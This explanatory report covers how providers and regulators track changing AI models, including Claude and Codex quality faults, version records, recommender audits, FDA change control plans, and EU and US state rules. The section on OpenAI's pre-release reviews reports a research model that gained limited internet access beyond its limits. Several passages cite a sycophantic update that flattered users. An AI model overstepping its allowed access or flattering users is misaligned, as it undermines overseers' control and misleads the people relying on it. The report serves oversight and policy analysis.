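Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its live systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a programmer who was surprised by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small part of a program against a known result. His point is a good one for the third fault, because a test can check directly, without statistics, whether a program returns the most probable token as it should. However, the test would have to cover the conditions in which the fault appeared.

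Similar problems returned in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding agent to three changes. In March, the company lowered the model's default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. Later that month, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. In April, a new line in the system prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words.

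Anthropic had tested that last change for several weeks without finding any harm. Afterwards it removed lines from the prompt one at a time, ran a wider range of evaluations, and found a 3% drop on one of them. The API was unaffected throughout, so a monitor that sent it the letter "x" every hour would have detected no problem while users of the coding agent got worse results.

Complaints that a model has got worse can also have several causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a week-long investigation of such complaints about the coding agent Codex. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a fault that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also having more conversations long enough that the software had to replace earlier messages with a summary, and the model does worse after each summary. The Codex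 team could trace individual complaints to the exact hardware involved because it had just improved its feedback tool to record this, whereas an outsider would have seen only that the model seemed to be getting worse.

### What version records would add

A *version identifier* is a label on each answer that shows which version of the model produced it. Without one, an auditor who collects answers for a day may mix answers from five versions and not know when each change happened.

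A hosted model can change while its API name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from early October 2025 with results that another project had published in mid-August. Both used the same API name, but the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. Results for the older GPT-4o were about the same on both dates, so a difference in testing method is a less likely explanation. Nobody outside OpenAI can say when ChatGPT-5 changed, or whether the cause was new weights, new instructions or something else.

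The identifier would have to cover the weights, the system prompt, the serving software and the hardware to settle such questions. An identifier for the weights alone would have stayed the same through all of Anthropic's faults. Outsiders would also have to trust that the identifier is accurate. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for trust, but Chauvin and colleagues cite a method that takes several minutes per proof for a moderately sized model.

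Stored checkpoints would let auditors ask an old version new questions. Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions because OpenAI still offered both, but Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months. If someone discovers a new kind of harmful answer after a version is withdrawn, outsiders can search any answers they saved from it, but they can't find out how it would have responded to new questions.

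As with the online shop, answering an individual complaint still depends on the provider's own logs, which some laws require it to keep. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues check only whether a set of answers fits a model's distribution. These tests can't show which version gave a particular user bad advice.

### Auditing a recommender that changes during the study

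Recommenders are harder to test from outside than language models because an auditor can't give a recommender the same input twice. What an account sees depends on its history, what other users have just done and which videos are available that day. Researchers therefore often create test accounts that follow a script, such as watching every cooking video to the end.

Suppose an audit tests whether watching videos about dieting leads a platform to recommend extreme diets. In the first week, accounts that watch a general mix of videos get 4% of their recommendations about extreme diets. In the second week, new accounts that watch dieting videos get 9%. The viewing could explain the five-point difference, but the platform may also have updated its recommender between the two measurements, or extreme diets may have become more popular.

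The remedy is to run both kinds of account at the same time and assign the scripts at random. If the general accounts get 7% in the second week, then viewing explains two of the five points, and the other three come from something that affected both kinds of account. Repeating the paired comparison in several weeks shows whether the effect is stable. The result is an average over all the versions that ran during the study, and the next version may behave differently.

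To track the platform itself, researchers can create new accounts every day and give each the same scripted history. Old accounts don't work because their growing histories change their recommendations even if the recommender stays the same. If what the new accounts see changes suddenly, something on the platform has changed, but only the platform can tell whether it was the model, the videos or other users' behaviour. Even the platform may struggle to tell if it keeps only daily snapshots of a model that changes every minute, as ByteDance does with Monolith.

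Scripted accounts also behave more predictably than people do. Researchers can instead ask volunteers to share records of what the platform showed them. These histories are realistic, but researchers don't control them. If volunteers see more extreme diets in January, the cause may be a new version of the recommender or their own New Year's resolutions. Researchers could ask a random half of the volunteers to change one habit, such as skipping all dieting videos for a week. The other half would serve as a comparison group, using the same versions of the recommender at the same time.

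## Rules for approving model changes in advance

Tests from outside can find a change only after it has reached users. Having a regulator review each new version before release would be impractical for a model updated every week. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can instead approve a set of future changes once, together with the procedure for making and testing them.

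### What a change control plan contains

A company normally has to apply to the FDA again before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law of December 2022 removed that requirement for changes that follow a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews as part of the original application to sell the device. The current guidance on plans for AI devices, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

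- a description of the planned modifications, including how each should change the device's performance
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

According to Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a consultancy's transcript of the previous edition, the company should list only a limited number of specific changes, state how often it expects to update the device, and set in advance the results that a new version must achieve. The impact assessment should cover each change separately, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. OpenAI's April 2025 update shows why the combined effect matters.

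FDA officials explained in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that plans are optional. A company can still apply separately for each significant change. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, however, the company has to follow it. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize the device or go to court.

### One update under a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Suppose the original version catches 90% of unstable episodes and gives a false alarm in 20% of stable periods. The plan lets the company retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided it can show that the share of unstable episodes caught is no more than three percentage points below the original's.

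The update then goes through these steps:

1. The company collects new patient records and sets some aside for testing, where the developers cannot see them.
2. It labels the records by the method the protocol specifies, such as a panel of clinicians.
3. It retrains the model on the remaining records.
4. It tests the new version on 1,000 unstable episodes and 1,000 stable periods. The new version catches 895 of the episodes and gives false alarms in 15% of the stable periods.
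5. It updates the instructions, tells users what has changed, records the results and releases the new version without applying to the FDA.

The new version passes because it caught 895 of 1,000 episodes, a sensitivity of 89.5% with a margin of error of 1.9 points. Its true sensitivity is therefore unlikely to be below 87.6%, which is above the 87% limit. If the company had tested only 200 episodes and the new version had caught 179, the measured sensitivity would be the same, but the true figure could be as low as 85.3%. The new version would then fail, and the company would have to record the failure and keep the old version.

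The supply of labels can restrict updates even when the regulator does not. If a company gets 200 labelled episodes a month, it needs five months to collect a test set of 1,000. It could test several versions on the same episodes, but developers would gradually learn which kinds of case the test contained. The FDA asks companies how they will prevent this.

It also asks them to compare each new version with both the original and the latest one, which guards against the kind of slow decline that Cursor's release tests could miss. A similar rule applies to competitors seeking clearance by showing that their device is equivalent to one already on sale. They have to compare their device with the version of the existing one from before any changes under the plan, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

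None of this protects patients if the labels are wrong. For example, when staff respond to an alarm in time to prevent an emergency, the alarm can be labeled false. A new version of the model that raised no alarm for such patients would then appear to meet the plan's goals.

### Changes that need a new submission

The FDA's other hypothetical examples show where the limits of a plan lie:

| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
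|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity maintained | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet the stated minimum | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
| Ventilator software | Better settings for one group of patients at particular hospitals | The same improvement, tested against a different reference standard |
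| X-ray software that finds misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |

In most of these examples, the new submission is necessary because the device would do something new or work in different conditions. In the ventilator example, the company had planned the improvement but could not use the *reference standard* (the method for deciding the right answer for each case) specified in its protocol.

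The rule that companies must keep the label specified in their protocol matters most when labels are slow to arrive. If a protocol requires a company to judge its model by whether patients are alive after 90 days, the company cannot switch to seven-day survival to release an update sooner. The rule stops companies from replacing the outcome that matters with a convenient proxy, but it also stops them from adopting a better label without another review. Most changes to the plan itself also need a new submission.

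### Devices that keep learning

The guidance also covers devices that train and update themselves without human review. The FDA treats these as more complex and says it will consider plans for them based on each device's risks and benefits. It suggests that companies set limits on what automatic updates can change and discuss them with the agency before applying. A plan can provide for updates at any frequency from yearly to continuous.

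Limits are necessary because a company cannot confirm the effect of each small adjustment. The monitor in the example needed 1,000 labelled episodes to pass one test, so if it changed every hour, each version would be replaced long before the company had enough evidence about it. The plan could instead let the software move its alarm threshold within a narrow range the company had tested in advance.

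Hospitals can also have different versions of a model if the plan explains which local conditions justify them. This makes testing harder, because a hospital that supplies 20 labelled episodes a month would need more than four years to supply 1,000 of its own.

To help with audits, the FDA asks companies to consider how they will show users which version produced a result, how they will link harmful events to particular updates, and whether they have criteria for rolling back an update. It also asks whether users can refuse an update, and whether the company will run old patient data through the new version and tell patients about important differences. These questions are not fixed requirements.

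Healthcare Dive reported that when the FDA issued the previous edition in December 2024, the AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt during use. The rules for continuous learning were therefore initially based on little practical experience.

The maker of a device built on a large language model may not control the underlying model. A plan cannot describe changes that the maker learns about only after another company has made them, and tests for changed behaviour may miss small changes. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August. The law firm Katten's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, notes that monitoring after release may have to include the underlying model as well as the maker's own.

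### How many devices have plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a pre-approved plan for model changes. Of those 28, 15 were in radiology. Medtech Insight's *International Regulators Issue Final Cybersecurity Guidance* counts around 107 devices with plans in total, and *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* counts more than 1,247 authorised AI devices by mid-2025. If the two counts date from about the same time and all 107 devices use AI, roughly 9% of authorised AI devices had a plan.

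A plan gives a company permission to update its device, so these figures don't show how many updates companies have made. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* documents one update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to reach the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original and perform no worse than it in each subgroup of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets.

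Outsiders often can't make such subgroup comparisons. Among the 168 devices from 2024, the public summaries gave the sex of the patients studied for 73 and their race or ethnicity for only 26. Even if a company has tested a later version thoroughly on the groups its plan names, doctors may have no starting figures to compare the results with.

Regulators in other countries are also interested in this approach. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued shared principles in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

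### The EU AI Act on changing systems

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea outside medicine. Before a company sells a *high-risk* system, such as software that ranks job applicants, it must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Article 43 requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change that the company did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes don't count as substantial under Article 43 when the company determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will remain compliant as it changes.

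Suppose a company plans to retrain its hiring model every three months, within stated limits on the model's accuracy and on differences in its results for men and women. The company doesn't need a new assessment to release versions that stay within those limits, but it does need one if it later adds an unplanned analysis of video interviews and this change affects compliance.

The Act is less strict than the FDA's system in that the company carries out the conformity assessment itself for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring. No outside body approves the planned changes beforehand, although authorities can later ask for the documentation.

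Article 15's requirement to limit feedback loops also matters for the hiring model, because retraining it every three months on the employer's records would not reveal which applicants it had wrongly rejected.

Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, partly to help identify risks and substantial modifications. The company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. That can be too short when labels arrive late. If an employer judges new staff after a year, the logs showing how the model ranked them may already be gone. Technical documentation must be kept for ten years, but it describes the system rather than individual decisions.

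Article 72 requires the supplier to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Under Article 73, the supplier must generally report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and some other cases.

### Which duties apply now

Most of these duties have no practical effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would apply them. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the rules on logs and feedback loops (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

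| Part of the Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definition of a substantial modification | In force since February 2025 |
| Logs and feedback loops in the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Logs and feedback loops in regulated products, such as lifts | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| New assessments and monitoring after release | Outside the postponed sections, but without practical effect until the high-risk rules apply |
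| Duties for general-purpose AI models | In force since August 2025 |

The fourth row follows from the structure of the Act, because Articles 43 and 72 concern only high-risk systems and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed.

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and did not suspend duties that already applied, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, therefore still have to keep their technical documentation, including test results, up to date. Developers of the most capable models also have to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. None of these developers needs EU approval before releasing an update.

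### Frontier models in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulate the developers of the most capable AI models. Neither law requires a state agency to approve a model or an update. Both require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

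California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses, and large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but it requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows SB 53's wording on modified models.

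This flexibility could let a large change through in small steps. Suppose a developer publishes a new report whenever an update raises a model's score on a test of dangerous skills by at least five points. Ten updates that each add one point would never require a report if the developer compared each version only with the previous one. Comparing each version with the one in the last published report would require a new report after five updates. The FDA's rule about comparing each version with the original serves the same purpose.

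For illustration, a model updated every five hours, as Cursor's has been, would go through 72 updates in 15 days and about 14 in 72 hours. Investigators could then rely on the report only if the developer had recorded which version was involved and kept a copy. A shorter deadline would make the evidence more likely to still exist but give the developer less time to work out what happened. SB 53 has a separate 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

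These deadlines begin only when the developer discovers an incident, so they don't shorten the label delay. If a model's bad advice causes harm that takes six months to appear, the developer's report isn't due until six months and 15 days after the model gave the advice.

### Reviews before release at OpenAI

Laboratories can adopt reviews that the law doesn't require. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before public release. It has also introduced *safety cases*, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

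The first review matters because a model can cause harm before its public release. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. A rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered that model. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. SB 53 also addresses this stage by requiring large developers to give the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

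Reviews between stages work best for new models, because a model that is already public has no later stage to enter. An update gets the same scrutiny only if the company treats the new version as a new model. Even then, as the April 2025 update showed, the value of a review depends on what it tests, which results can stop a release and whether managers can overrule those results.

### Harmful changes and delayed repairs

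The argument for approving changes in advance is that it makes a company set its standards before it knows the results or feels pressure to release. If OpenAI had committed itself beforehand to a sycophancy test, it could not have let its A/B tests outweigh a failed result. Vaid and colleagues' simulations of hospital models offer further indirect evidence. One retrained model gave far more false alarms, and a plan with a minimum specificity would have blocked it, provided the test used reliable labels.

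But this evidence shows only that suitable tests could stop some bad updates, not that regulators would choose those tests or that devices with approved plans harm fewer patients. A plan also offers little protection against faults that nobody has anticipated. If OpenAI had written one in early 2025 with the tests it had then, the sycophantic model might have passed.

The opposing argument is that approval delays repairs and leaves stale models in use. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgical society, warns that without well-designed change control plans, regulation could keep beneficial improvements from patients. This argument supports keeping approval but applying it to plans instead of individual updates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated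 rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents businesses that would have to follow the rules, though it accepts that rules can be too lax as well as too strict.

Experiments give this side some support. In Sadeghian and colleagues' tests, removing the trial before full release usually improved results when retraining required few resources. The performance of the UK heart-surgery models also declined, which shows that leaving a medical model unchanged can be unsafe. However, the experiments counted every wrong prediction equally, even though one harmful medical update can outweigh many small improvements. Neither study measured a delay caused by a regulator.

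The EU's transitional rules could also encourage companies to put off useful redesigns of old systems to avoid new duties. Under Article 111 of the amended rules, reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, most high-risk systems already on the market when those duties begin will stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

Whether reviewing updates before release does more good than harm depends partly on how quickly people would notice a bad update. Suppose a good update to a hospital model prevents ten missed emergencies a month, while a bad one causes 40 more a month until the hospital discovers the fault. An outside review takes five months and catches every bad update, but delaying a good update for that long results in 50 missed emergencies. If the hospital would otherwise discover a bad update after three months, stopping it prevents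 120 missed emergencies, and the review does more good than harm only if more than about 29% of proposed updates are bad. If discovery would take a year, stopping a bad update prevents 480 missed emergencies, and the threshold falls to about 9%.

Slow labels strengthen the case for reviewing updates before release, because a company that relied on correcting mistakes afterward would correct them late. They also make review harder, since reviewers have no outcomes for the new version and have to judge it on older cases. When review is less reliable, a larger share of updates would have to be bad to justify the delay that review causes.

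A change control plan can shorten the delay while keeping the tests. If the hospital's supplier could complete the planned tests in two weeks, a good update would arrive about four and a half months sooner than it would after the outside review. The plan could also permit an immediate rollback to the earlier version, because that version has already passed its tests. A rollback would undo a bad update like the one OpenAI withdrew, but it would not help if the patients or their treatment had changed so much that the earlier version was also unsafe.
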